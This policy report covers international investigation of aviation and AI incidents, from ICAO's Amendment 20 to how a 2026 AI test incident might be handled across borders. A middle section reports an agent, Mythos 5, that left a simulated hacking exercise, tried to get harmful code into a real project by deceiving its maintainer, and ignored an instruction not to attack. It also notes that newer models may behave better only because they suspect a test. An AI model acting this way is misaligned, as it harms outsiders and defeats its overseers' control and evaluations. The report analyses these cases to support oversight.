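China issued a preliminary report after 30 days and statements on the first two anniversaries. According to the second statement, investigators had found nothing wrong with the aircraft, the crew's qualifications or the weather, which left the dive unexplained. MiGFlug's *ICAO Rewrites the Crash Investigation Rulebook* points out that China was still withholding its final report when ICAO changed its rules in March 2026. The 12-month target for that report had passed three years earlier. The United States could ask China for consent to publish the safety issues itself, but under Annex 13 China could block publication by refusing.

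Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 minutes after it left Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people on board. Iran denied this for three days. As the state of occurrence, it then led the investigation into the actions of its own armed forces. In its final report, published in March 2021, Iran blamed an air defence crew that had mistaken the airliner for a hostile target. Canada's Transportation Safety Board objected that the report did not explain the underlying causes, such as why Iran had left its airspace open to airliners hours after firing missiles at US forces in Iraq.

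Canada had lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents, but Annex 13 gave it only the narrow rights of a country whose citizens die in an accident. It therefore set up its own forensic team, which could use intelligence and public evidence but had no power to question Iranian soldiers or demand military records. In June 2021 the team reported that it had found no evidence of a premeditated attack, and that Iran's civil and military authorities had been reckless and incompetent. Canada agreed with Iran on the immediate cause but went much further on responsibility, which a safety investigation would leave to other proceedings. It could not fill the gaps in Iran's account of what had happened inside the missile unit.

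Ukraine delegated the investigation of Malaysia Airlines flight 17 to the Netherlands, which had lost 196 citizens. A missile had destroyed the aircraft over eastern Ukraine six days earlier, on 17 July 2014, killing 298 people. Ukraine was fighting Russian-backed separatists there, so many people would have doubted its findings about whose missile it was. The Dutch Safety Board reported in October 2015 that a Buk surface-to-air missile had brought the aircraft down. It also found that Ukraine had sufficient reason to close the airspace beforehand, which Ukrainian investigators might have been reluctant to say.

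But armed groups held the crash site, so Ukraine could not hand over the evidence there, and the Dutch could not start recovering the wreckage until November 2014. A separate criminal investigation by five countries, rather than the board, tried to establish who had fired the missile, and a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence in 2022.

The law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that accidents involving conflict zones, suspected hostile acts or defence secrets make up a disproportionate share of the investigations that never produce a full public report. It adds that conflicts of interest can slow an inquiry or narrow its scope when a state body is the operator, regulator or air traffic controller.

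### Amendment 20 to Annex 13

ICAO's council adopted Amendment 20 on 27 March 2026 in response to such cases. ICAO says some states had ended investigations or transferred them entirely to other organisations, so the final report came late or never appeared. The main concern was accidents linked to "unlawful interference", which covers hijacking, sabotage and attacks on aircraft. The new guidance applies whenever an actual or perceived conflict of interest could undermine confidence in the findings.

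Chakib, in *Proposed Amendment to Annex 13*, a presentation from ICAO's Middle East office, describes where the main changes fit in the text:

- A note below paragraph 5.11 clarifies that the state of occurrence must still investigate when someone has unlawfully interfered with the aircraft.
- A new Attachment G gives guidance on conflicts of interest.
- Paragraph 5.4.3 loses the word "available" before "evidential material", because some authorities could read it as permission to hold back sensitive evidence.

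ICAO lists "measures States may take to enhance transparency and credibility". A state with a conflict of interest may delegate the investigation to another state or to a regional investigation organisation. Or it may keep the investigation, invite ICAO or third countries to observe, and promptly give the public verified facts.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2026) describes delegation as voluntary and places it in the guidance. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2026) explains that the amendment's standards do bind states, though states keep their usual right to notify a difference. The amendment applies from 23 November 2028.

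The change on evidence is the firmest of the three because investigators must now have unrestricted access to evidence without delay. But only the authority running the investigation gets that access, so the change would not have helped Canada see Iran's military records.

Iran could still investigate its own missile crew under the amended rules. It was already free to delegate the inquiry in 2020, as Ukraine had delegated one in 2014. Canada would gain a text to cite, since a government that did not delegate such an inquiry would be ignoring ICAO's published advice. Observers might help more. They can't control the findings, but they can say whether investigators examined the evidence they say they did. An embarrassed government may also find it easier to admit two observers than to hand over the whole inquiry.

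### The UK institute's test of July 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute had a much milder conflict of interest in July 2026. It was testing seven models on simulated hacking exercises. In ten of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the exercise, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code accepted into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer. A human reviewer refused the code. UK AISI's *Incident Report* found no real-world harm, so most definitions would class the incident as a near miss.

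The institute handled the first days well. Its security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour. The institute told GitHub, the US platform that hosts the project, before publishing its report on 4 August, and worked with GitHub to notify the users the agent had contacted. The whole process took a week, much less time than OpenAI needed to handle the Medicare breach.

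Both organisations had a stake in the explanation. The institute had deliberately left internet access open and switched off some safeguards, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It had misconfigured some tasks, which made them seem impossible to solve within the rules. Anthropic had built the model and was selling newer ones. Each published an inquiry on 23 October, 87 days after the institute discovered the problem.

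| | UK AI Security Institute | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Material | The most serious run, which it recreated in simulation, and 100 other simulated scenarios | Records of the nine runs in which Mythos 5 had gone outside the exercise, and comparisons with other models |
| Finding on Mythos 5 | It used invalid arguments to treat real people as part of the exercise | It behaved the most aggressively of the models compared, and the case was about as serious as an earlier one involving the same model |
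| Why newer models behaved better | Improved training or greater awareness of being tested; the institute can't tell which | Improved training may have contributed |

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report the institute's inquiry in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They returned the model to the point just before it submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 simulated runs. When the researchers also added an instruction not to attack, it continued in three of 25. Yet when they asked it directly in the same circumstances, it often acknowledged that the attack would harm a real person.

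These results make a simple misunderstanding an unlikely explanation, but they don't settle what caused the original event. The model's summary of its earlier work had used words such as "persona" for real people, and the researchers replaced these with neutral terms before every experiment. The reruns therefore can't show how much the misleading summary mattered in July.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers all nine Mythos 5 runs in question. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) compares the two inquiries. By its account, Anthropic judged that the model had departed somewhat less from its task than in the earlier case, because the model had tried permitted methods first.

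The institute and Anthropic disagree about how to interpret the newer models' results. In the institute's 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 in none. Anthropic thinks better training may explain the improvement. But the newer models also suspected much more often that they were being tested, whereas Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in real use. The institute's caution is better supported, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the more reassuring explanation.

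The institute had its own reason to look for the cause in the model. Its October inquiry deliberately covers only the model's behaviour and leaves out the test's design and security. The institute had listed its own mistakes in August and published a separate account of its security changes in October, but nobody outside the institute has published an examination of why it made those mistakes.

### What a third party could add

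An outside investigator could ask the institute why it did not reconsider open internet access as models became more capable, and ask Anthropic what it knew about Mythos 5's tendencies before the test and whether it passed that on. Neither organisation is well placed to answer for the other, and each has a reason to judge itself leniently.

The investigator could also try to separate the institute's errors from the model's. Mythos 5 attempted the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs with the flawed instructions, according to XenoSpectrum. But UK AISI also saw agents leave the exercise when they had everything they needed to solve it properly. Someone with no stake in the findings could rerun the exercise in simulation with correct and flawed instructions, each with and without an explicit ban on contacting outsiders. The results would show whether evaluators could prevent nearly all the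 bad behaviour simply by adding the ban, or whether it makes little difference and the developer has more to fix.

Järviniemi and colleagues also lacked training records. They suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching whatever conclusion let it finish the task, but they could not check. Anthropic has those records, but when it examined its training after the earlier incidents, it could not identify a single root cause of the biased reasoning. An outsider with the same records might do no better, but other developers would have more reason to accept its findings.

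A third party would also be a more independent check. The institute and Anthropic shared findings as they worked, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately. The institute also used Anthropic's Opus 5 to run its simulations and classify the results, including those for Opus 5 itself. A reviewer could classify a sample by hand, or use another company's model and see whether the percentages changed.

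The institute has arranged for METR to conduct an independent review, which was still to come when the October inquiries appeared. Its value will depend on the terms. Separately that month, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's review. Anthropic redacted nothing, METR changed none of its conclusions, and the reviewers expected different terms in future. But readers can't know whether reviewers soften a draft because they know it could be vetoed. No one should be able to veto the UK review, and it should cover the institute's decisions as well as the model's.

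An AI agreement could go further than Amendment 20 by making outside involvement compulsory. If a government body built, ran or approved the AI system, or failed to protect a system that an agent broke into, its state would have to delegate the inquiry or accept two observers from other countries, who could publish any disagreement. The rule would cover Australia's review of the Medicare breach and the institute's review. Governments will dislike it because it would apply when they are most embarrassed. Observers would be enough for a near miss like the British one, but full delegation would make more sense after deaths.

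### When the developer's state will not help

The British case involved two willing organisations. But if the US government had told OpenAI not to give Australia any records of the Medicare breach, Australia would have had four main options, and none would have guaranteed access to the agent's logs.

It could conduct its own forensic inquiry, as Canada did. The portal's server logs would show what the agent did there, but not what OpenAI had told it to do or who had approved its permissions. Investigators also could not buy access to the model to test it, because OpenAI never released it. With a public model, they could copy some of the UK institute's methods, but they would lack the original transcripts and the model's full reasoning, which the institute had.

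The cost is mostly for specialists and computing. Even with OpenAI's help, METR's work on the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 worth of model access. Investigators who have only part of the evidence may also make errors by relying on suspicion for the rest, so they should publish what they could not check alongside what they found.

Conditions on market access put pressure on the company. Parliament could require any developer selling AI in Australia to preserve its records after an incident and answer investigators' questions, and let a regulator suspend the product if the developer refused. Such pressure worked for Italy against OpenAI in 2023, but much of the harm from a suspension falls on local users. If a hospital relies on the suspended model, the suspension may harm its patients more than the original incident did. The developer's government may also retaliate with tariffs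 or restrictions of its own.

Suspending a company's services also works badly when the company wants to cooperate but its own government forbids it. OpenAI would have to either break US law or lose its Australian customers, and it would probably give up the customers. Australia should find out who is refusing before it suspends anything. If the US government is refusing, diplomats have a better chance of changing its position than a regulator does. In the Medicare case, suspension would also have punished ChatGPT users for something an internal research agent did. Excluding OpenAI from new government contracts would have been a narrower response, although agencies would have had fewer suppliers to choose from.

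A joint request would give small countries more leverage. A company may prefer to lose a country that provides 0.2% of its revenue than to share its records. Twenty such countries making the same demand would put 4% of its revenue at risk. The company's home government would also find a joint request harder to dismiss as one country's grievance.

Joint action takes time. After Iran shot down Flight 752, Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom worked together, but they did not take Iran to the International Court of Justice until July 2023, three and a half years later. Partners also have to agree on what to ask, share sensitive evidence with each other and accept some compromise, and a country that depends on the developer's state for its defence may decline to sign. The affected state should therefore send its own preservation request without waiting for partners.

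Publishing the refusal is the easiest option. Officials would state what they asked for and when, who refused, the reason given, and which questions remain open. A bank or hospital choosing an AI supplier might take this into account, so publicity is more likely to influence a company than a government. Despite years of press coverage of its missing crash report, China has still not explained the dive. Publication can end private talks that were making progress, and a careless notice could reveal an unrepaired weakness. Some refusals have good reasons, such as protecting patients' privacy, so the notice should include the refusing party's reply.

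A fixed deadline would make publishing a refusal less hostile. If the law required officials to publish every refusal after 30 days, a minister would not have to decide whether to offend an ally, and the company would know from the start how long it had to negotiate. By the 30th day, the affected state should have its own inquiry under way and know which other countries will join its request. It could then reserve suspension for a developer that still refuses, has no legal bar to cooperating, and sells a product users can do without for a while.

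## Publishing findings and checking that fixes are made

If the affected state gets the evidence it needs, its investigators must then write a report that may criticise a company, a regulator and public bodies in several countries. The investigators have no power over most of these organisations, and the report can prevent another incident only if the organisations accept its findings and act on them.

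### What a cross-border report must settle

Governments should agree on who approves the final report before anyone drafts it. In aviation, the country that runs the investigation decides. When the country where an accident happened delegates the whole investigation to another country, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) expects that second country to issue the final report too. The same rule would suit AI incidents. A joint team with no lead country would need a voting rule so that no single member could block the report.

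Governments that disagree with the findings need a more reliable way to publish their objections than aviation gives them. Ethiopia responded to the NTSB's objections on flight 302 by printing a link to outdated comments. Each government could file its final comments as a dated document, which the lead state would have to publish unaltered on the same day as the report. If it didn't, the government that filed the comments could publish them itself.

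The public report has to leave out some material, such as unrepaired weaknesses, patients' records and what engineers said in confidence. It should list each kind of omission, the reason for it and who decided on it. Otherwise readers can't tell whether investigators found nothing about a company's training methods or removed what they found.

It is also unclear who should receive the recommendations. ICAO explains that under Annex 13, investigators send them to the investigation authorities of the other states concerned, but most countries have no such authority for AI. If Australia wanted OpenAI to change how it restricts internet access during tests, there would be no US investigation authority to write to. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House has asked a senior defence official to design a process for developers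 to report incidents to the federal government. That process might eventually give foreign investigators a contact too.

For now, Australia should write directly to OpenAI, because it can make the change, and send a copy to US officials, who may be able to check the reply. Recommendations about the law should go to the regulator or legislature. Indonesia addressed separate recommendations to Boeing and the FAA after the Lion Air crash for the same reason.

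Investigators should also show each recipient a draft of the recommendation. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) consults the recipient on the wording before it issues a recommendation. A developer may know that a proposed fix won't work, and investigators are better off hearing this before publication, provided the developer can't veto the recommendation.

### How aviation and shipping circulate lessons

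ICAO keeps a public e-library of final reports, and states must send ICAO their reports on aircraft over 5,700 kg. An investigator in Kenya can therefore read Indonesia's findings without having to request them.

Since few people have time to read whole reports, ICAO also has a database of "safety recommendations of global concern". These are recommendations to a national aviation authority or to ICAO about a systemic weakness that is likely to recur, could have significant consequences and needs timely action. Investigators proposed the database at a meeting in 2008, and ICAO asked states for entries in 2011. It now holds about 400 recommendations and is meant to include the replies to them. But ICAO warns that it may contain inaccuracies, and states can't yet update their own entries.

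Shipping has a similar system under the Casualty Investigation Code of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. States must investigate every "very serious" casualty and submit the report to the IMO. A casualty is very serious if it involves the total loss of a ship, a death or severe damage to the environment. The IMO also invites states to enter the basic facts in its shared database as soon as possible, so other countries can learn of an accident long before the report is ready. An IMO committee approves short "lessons learned", which the IMO circulates to seafarers.

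The maritime code gives victims' countries more say than Annex 13 does. A country whose citizens died can ask to comment on the draft report. Investigators must also tell a government how they dealt with its comments if the outcome directly affects its interests.

The IMO is revising the code. The Nautical Institute (2026), a professional body for mariners, supports a draft that replaces "causal factor" with "contributing factor", because accidents rarely have a single cause. AI investigators should adopt this wording. In the invented drug-dosing case, the update, the firm's instructions and the doctors' trust in the software could all be contributing factors.

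AI has no comparable library. OpenAI, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute published their 2026 findings separately, in different formats, and nobody keeps a common list of their recommendations or of what was done about them.

### How often recommendations lead to action

Little is known about how often safety recommendations are carried out, even in aviation. In the UK, as under Annex 13, recipients of a recommendation must reply within 90 days but don't have to comply. In 2012–13, Canada's Transportation Safety Board judged that 60% of its past aviation recommendations had received a satisfactory response, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The figure is old, comes from one country and depends on the board's own judgement. It also covers recommendations of different ages, some of which may have led to changes since then.

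Many investigations never produce public recommendations. *Silence as Risk* (Stovold, Wilson and Bond, 2026) cites data from the airline association IATA showing that only 57% of 269 accidents between 2018 and 2023 led to a published final report, though some reports on the later accidents may still appear. The most common source of delay is a parallel criminal or court case. Australia could face similar delays because it is considering criminal charges over the Medicare breach.

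The marine insurers' paper *Casualty Investigations* (IUMI, 2026) supports a modest remedy for late reports, a facility on the IMO's website that would show the status of each investigation, with updates at set intervals. A version for AI incidents could also list every recommendation, the reply to it and evidence that the change was made. It would cost little and would let countries compare completion rates.

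### GovAI's seven recommendations

Kara's September 2026 brief for GovAI examines why existing US state and EU rules don't reliably make models safer after an incident. The public learned of the year's incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, victims and government evaluators. California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's mandatory reporting threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share lessons across the industry. A serious failure could therefore become public without anyone having to report it or tell other developers what went wrong.

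The brief makes seven recommendations to policymakers. The last two columns of the table apply them to incidents that cross borders.

| Recommendation | Would it work across borders as written? | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses | Partly | Notice to other countries exposed to the same failure |
| 2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | Partly | Notice to the affected state |
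| 3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | No | A lead state and rights for the others |
| 4. Require more reliable attribution of agents | Mostly | A common format |
| 5. Specify what data developers must preserve | Mostly | Access for foreign investigators |
| 6. Pilot safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports | No | Matching promises from other governments |
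| 7. Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share lessons across industry | Partly | Results that foreign governments and developers can see |

The second recommendation would have made the most difference in 2026, because the Medicare, Gemini and Hugging Face incidents all happened during training or testing. US agencies have already drafted a definition that covers such cases. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight, even if no outsider is affected. It also defines near misses. But the practices are voluntary, and even if a state made the definition binding, it would still have to send the reports to other countries.

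Better attribution would help victims in any country, since they often can't tell that an AI agent was involved. Hoefer describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to police in Philadelphia in July. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. If the agent had carried an identifier that outsiders could check, the police could have contacted Anthropic themselves. A foreign police force could do the same if developers everywhere used compatible formats.

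A requirement for independent investigation is harder to apply across borders. An American investigator with no ties to OpenAI would be independent of the company, but Australians might also want independence from the US government. The requirement should therefore include a right for the affected state to appoint a representative. Without one, even excellent US investigators might never ask why Services Australia took so long to act on OpenAI's email.

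The rule on preserved data would help investigators abroad almost immediately, because logs that California requires a company to keep would also exist when an Australian investigator asks for them. The EU's six-month minimum for high-risk systems could run out before a request for mutual legal assistance produced anything, so two years would be safer for records connected with an incident.

As Hoefer notes, plaintiffs and prosecutors can also use a company's candid report. A safe harbour therefore protects a company from some penalties if it reports candidly. But California can't promise that Australia won't prosecute. Governments could instead agree not to use a company's confidential safety report as evidence against it, but could still build a case from other sources. The protection shouldn't cover a company that hides or destroys records.

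The seventh recommendation covers what happens after the investigation, and the EU's code of practice partly meets it. Companies that sign the code must describe an incident's root cause and their corrective measures to the AI Office, send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and file a final report within 60 days after that. In their guidance, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA also tell developers to verify and strengthen containment before restarting their agents. The Hugging Face attack came soon after OpenAI restarted its tests in July, so someone other than the team that wants to resume should verify the containment.

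Some developers already have a channel for sharing lessons through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement among member companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but found it unclear how the agreement is used. Lessons shared only within the Forum won't reach a Chinese developer or a small firm with the same problem. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) warns against treating information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as the same thing. A regulator needs to know who was responsible for a failure, while another developer mainly needs to know how to test for it.

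### How much to publish

An AI incident report may be more dangerous to publish than an air crash report, which rarely helps anyone cause a crash. A reader with access to the same AI model could repeat the failure by following the account. The risk is greatest when the report describes an unrepaired weakness or how someone got past a model's safeguards.

Secrecy also does harm, because hospitals can't protect themselves from a fault they haven't heard of, and independent researchers can't correct a mistaken explanation they haven't read. A company can also try to keep an embarrassing fact secret by calling it dangerous. Investigators should therefore publish the consequences, the contributing factors and the decisions people made, and withhold only the details that would help someone repeat the failure.

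A tiered report gives different readers different amounts of detail. A starting point is the proposal by Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, that developers share safety information with governments, other developers and independent experts.

In the drug-dosing case, suppose investigators find that after the update, the model misreads certain wording in a patient's notes. Anyone able to edit the notes could then cause an overdose deliberately. The investigators might divide their report like this:

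| Reader | Contents | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The product's name, the dates, the twelve overdoses and two deaths, the contributing factors, the recommendations and replies, and a list of what is withheld | A safety warning at once; the report after the fix has passed its tests |
| Governments of all countries where hospitals use the assistant | The public contents, plus the exact versions, the hospitals affected in that country and a way to search records for more cases | As soon as investigators confirm the fault |
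| Other developers of medical models | The type of error, invented patient notes that trigger it, and the safeguards that catch it | Within days, under a confidentiality agreement |

Patients' names and interview records would stay with the investigators. Governments and developers could use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that cybersecurity staff already use to show how widely a document may be shared. The US guidance is labeled "TLP:CLEAR", which means anyone may share it.

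Governments can misuse the details too. An intelligence agency might exploit an unrepaired weakness in a model that hospitals or banks use abroad. Investigators should therefore give governments enough information to find and protect victims, but not a working method for causing the failure. They should also let a few independent experts read the full text and say publicly whether the omissions are justified.

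Every withheld passage should have a review date, perhaps 90 days after the fix. If investigators want to keep it secret longer, they should have to publish a reason. Without a date, a temporary restriction could easily become permanent because nobody remembers to lift it.

### Fixing hosted models and released weights

When a developer hosts its model centrally, one fix can protect users everywhere. In the invented case, the developer could withdraw the faulty update in an afternoon, making patients safer in D, E and any country where nobody had yet noticed an overdose. In aviation, airlines have to modify each aircraft. But a central fix may miss customers who run an older version or a private copy of the model, so the developer should give investigators a list of these customers.

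Investigators should test the fix themselves. Suppose the faulty version gave too high a dose in 2% of relevant test cases. If the repaired version gets 150 cases right in a row, investigators can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 2%, which hardly shows an improvement. They would need about 1,500 correct answers in a row to be equally confident that the rate had fallen at least tenfold. Some of the cases should be new to the developer, who could otherwise train the model to pass the test without removing the fault. Investigators should repeat the test after later updates, which could bring the fault back.

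Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can publish a corrected version and ask websites to take down the old one, but it can't recall the copies on other people's machines. The recommendations then have to go to many more recipients, such as the platforms that host the model, the firms that build products on it and the hospitals that bought those products. A medicines regulator could order hospitals to stop using the old version, but criminals who prefer that version will keep using it.

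*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that open models and agents urgently need independent incident reporting. It cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a self-spreading computer worm. The developer of such a model may never see the failure, so investigators have to rely on reports from users and victims.

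Released weights also complicate the timing of a tiered report. Some copies will always remain unsafe, so investigators who waited for a complete fix would never publish. Investigators should release advice on detecting and blocking the failure as soon as they have it, and restrict the instructions for reproducing it for as long as people still use the old copies.

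## Which international body could coordinate investigations

The confidential version of an investigation report has to reach every government whose hospitals, banks or agencies use the faulty model, but no international body is responsible for sending it. Nor does any body keep a worldwide list of contacts for AI incidents or have the power to convene a dozen affected states to choose a lead. The network of AI safety institutes, the OECD with the G7, or the United Nations could take on this work, or governments could create a new institution.

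A coordinator needs much less power than an investigator. It could forward notices, store reports in a common format and keep a roster of experts without seeing a developer's logs. But governments would have to trust it with descriptions of unfixed weaknesses, so its membership and independence matter even if it never investigates anything.

| | Institutes' network | OECD and G7 | United Nations | New institution |
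|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Methods for testing advanced AI | Definitions, policy and voluntary reporting | Scientific assessment and discussion | Whatever its founders agree |
| Members | Nine countries and the EU at its founding, including the US but not China | 38 countries in the OECD; seven and the EU in the G7 | Nearly every country | Unknown |
| Access to evidence | What each institute can get, mostly by agreement with developers | What governments and companies choose to send | None, unless the Security Council intervenes | Depends on its treaty |
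| Staff | Specialists employed by the members | A permanent secretariat at the OECD, none at the G7 | A large secretariat and 40 outside experts | None yet |
| Independence | Government bodies, some of which run risky tests themselves | Answers to mostly wealthy governments | Experts serve in a personal capacity, but five states have a veto in the Security Council | Depends on its funding and voting rules |

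### The institutes' network

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, governments agreed to set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco that November. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the EU. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK's institute became the coordinator.

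The members have tested models together several times. In the first exercise, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method changed the results. In the second, members tested two models in ten languages. A third exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents, including whether they leaked sensitive information or could carry out cyberattacks.

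This is useful practice for an investigation. If Australia and the UK each rerun a faulty model and get different error rates, investigators have to work out whether the model varied or the tests did. The institutes have more experience with that problem than any other group of governments. But the first two exercises used models whose weights anyone could download, so they didn't show whether members could obtain a closed model, let alone an agent's logs or interviews with the engineers who approved its permissions.

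The network's founding mission covered research, testing, common guidance and help for countries with less technical capacity. It did not include investigating incidents, and the new name suggests an even stronger focus on measurement. A member could still use its own national powers to lend specialists to an inquiry. The network could keep a list of willing specialists, with their languages and security clearances, so that an affected state wouldn't have to search for them in the first week after an incident.

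The network would be an awkward coordinator, however. The UK's institute coordinates it, and would have had a conflict of interest in the July 2026 incident, which happened during the institute's own tests. Many institutes also rely on developers' goodwill for access to unreleased models, which gives them a reason to avoid offending those companies. The network would be better suited to supplying experts for inquiries that another body convenes.

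### The OECD and the G7

The G7 began its Hiroshima process on advanced AI in 2023, under Japan's presidency, and produced a voluntary code of conduct. The code asks developers to share information and report incidents to one another, governments and researchers. The OECD runs a reporting framework for the code, in which companies describe how they manage risks, but they can complete a report without disclosing any incidents.

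The OECD's main advantage is that it has already done much of the clerical work. It has definitions of AI incidents, a monitor that tracks them in the news and a form for reporting them, and its permanent staff could maintain a register of investigations. Its Nuclear Energy Agency also runs a confidential system with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) through which countries share lessons from unusual events at nuclear power plants. A similar system for AI could hold the tier of a report meant only for governments.

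Under the OECD's convention against bribing foreign officials, examiners from other member countries visit a state and publish an assessment of how well it enforces the rules. Examiners could check in the same way whether a state has an independent AI investigator and a law on preserving logs. This would need a new agreement, because the OECD's existing AI work does not oblige members to accept such visits.

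China, India and most African countries belong to neither the OECD nor the G7. Membership also hasn't settled the differences among the allies that do belong. Euronews' *G7 summit* (2026) reports that leaders met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral in June, soon after the Trump administration had blocked all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most powerful models. Anthropic complied quickly. The UK's institute was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 by late July, so the block evidently didn't shut out every ally for long. But any coordinator that relies on rerunning an American model would have to plan for another block.

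### The United Nations

Of the bodies that could coordinate investigations, the UN has the widest membership but the least technical access. The 40 experts on its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assess existing evidence about AI's risks and benefits. They could compare published investigations and identify recurring causes, but they can't demand unpublished records, and the panel's remit excludes military AI.

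Governments discuss AI policy in a separate forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), co-written by Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, reports that 170 countries took part. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora want developers to publish safety protocols and incidents after deployment to be monitored and reported. They also point out that the panel has no formal channel into the Dialogue, and ask the UN to create one before the next meeting in May.

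Finlay and Bogantes Zamora list other steps the UN could take immediately, such as a common safety baseline and a trust fund to help poorer countries take part. They also suggest that a few countries test rules together and publish the results. The trust fund could support incident investigations, for example by paying for a small country's health ministry to send an expert abroad to examine a model, though none of these steps is itself a system for investigating incidents.

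The Security Council debated AI on 23 September 2026. It can also support or create investigations. Four days after the loss of Flight MH17, it demanded access to the crash site and backed an international investigation. In 2015 it created a body to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria, but Russia ended that body two years later by vetoing its renewal. The United States and China have the same veto and are home to many of the leading AI developers, so the Council is unlikely to order either to hand over a company's records. The Council might help if an attack by an AI agent threatened peace and both countries wanted to know who was behind it.

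On 23 November the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Barbados. According to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, the Finnish government saw the main message as being that AI should be human-centred and well governed, with its benefits shared more evenly. These are general aims and don't set out what to do on the first day after an incident.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a specialised UN agency, might offer more practical help. It encourages countries to set up national computer incident response teams, which deal with cyberattacks and exchange information across borders. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) proposes extending this mandate to AI incidents that are not security breaches. The proposal concerns telecommunications, where a network's AI might give some customers worse service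 because of bias, or gradually perform worse without being attacked.

The proposal would give many countries a contact point without a new office, and OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach might have been read sooner if it had gone to a response team instead of the public inbox. But response teams mainly stop attacks and restore services, and their staff may not be trained to find out why a model gave a patient the wrong dose. Agarwal and Nene also don't develop the ITU idea into an international system; it is the last of their eight recommendations for India. The ITU's role should probably end once the notice has reached the right investigators.

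### What leaders promised in autumn 2026

The idea of a new institution gained political support in September, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 21 September, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a short statement about the most capable models, known as "frontier" models. According to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), 22 leaders from 20 countries backed it at launch, including one who signed for the European Commission.

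The leaders made requests of others more than commitments of their own:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
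- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models reach certain levels of capability.

Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026) reports that about 30 countries had signed by 2 November and that Norway was pressing the EU for concrete results. The leaders' meeting on 28 October, where Singapore proposed its reporting pilot, led only to a plan for expert-level talks, and there is no sign that the leaders agreed to any joint investigations.

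France's president, Emmanuel Macron, convened leaders and AI executives on 9 November, and some of them signed a longer text, agreeing on three strategic commitments. The French presidency (Élysée) published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full wording and lists the signatories.

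Under the first, they will establish a common framework for evaluating the most capable models and managing their risks. They will publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and create a shared public repository. They also recognise the institutes' network as a way to make test results comparable, but give it no role in handling incidents.

Under the second commitment, on responsibility, developers will disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and will support independent evaluation "where appropriate". They also promise mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use, which would cover the experimental agent in the Medicare breach. But stopping an agent can erase the evidence of what it was doing, and the developers didn't promise to keep a copy first. Governments recognise a need for clear legal responsibility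 when large-scale damage crosses borders, but this concerns who pays for the damage rather than what caused it.

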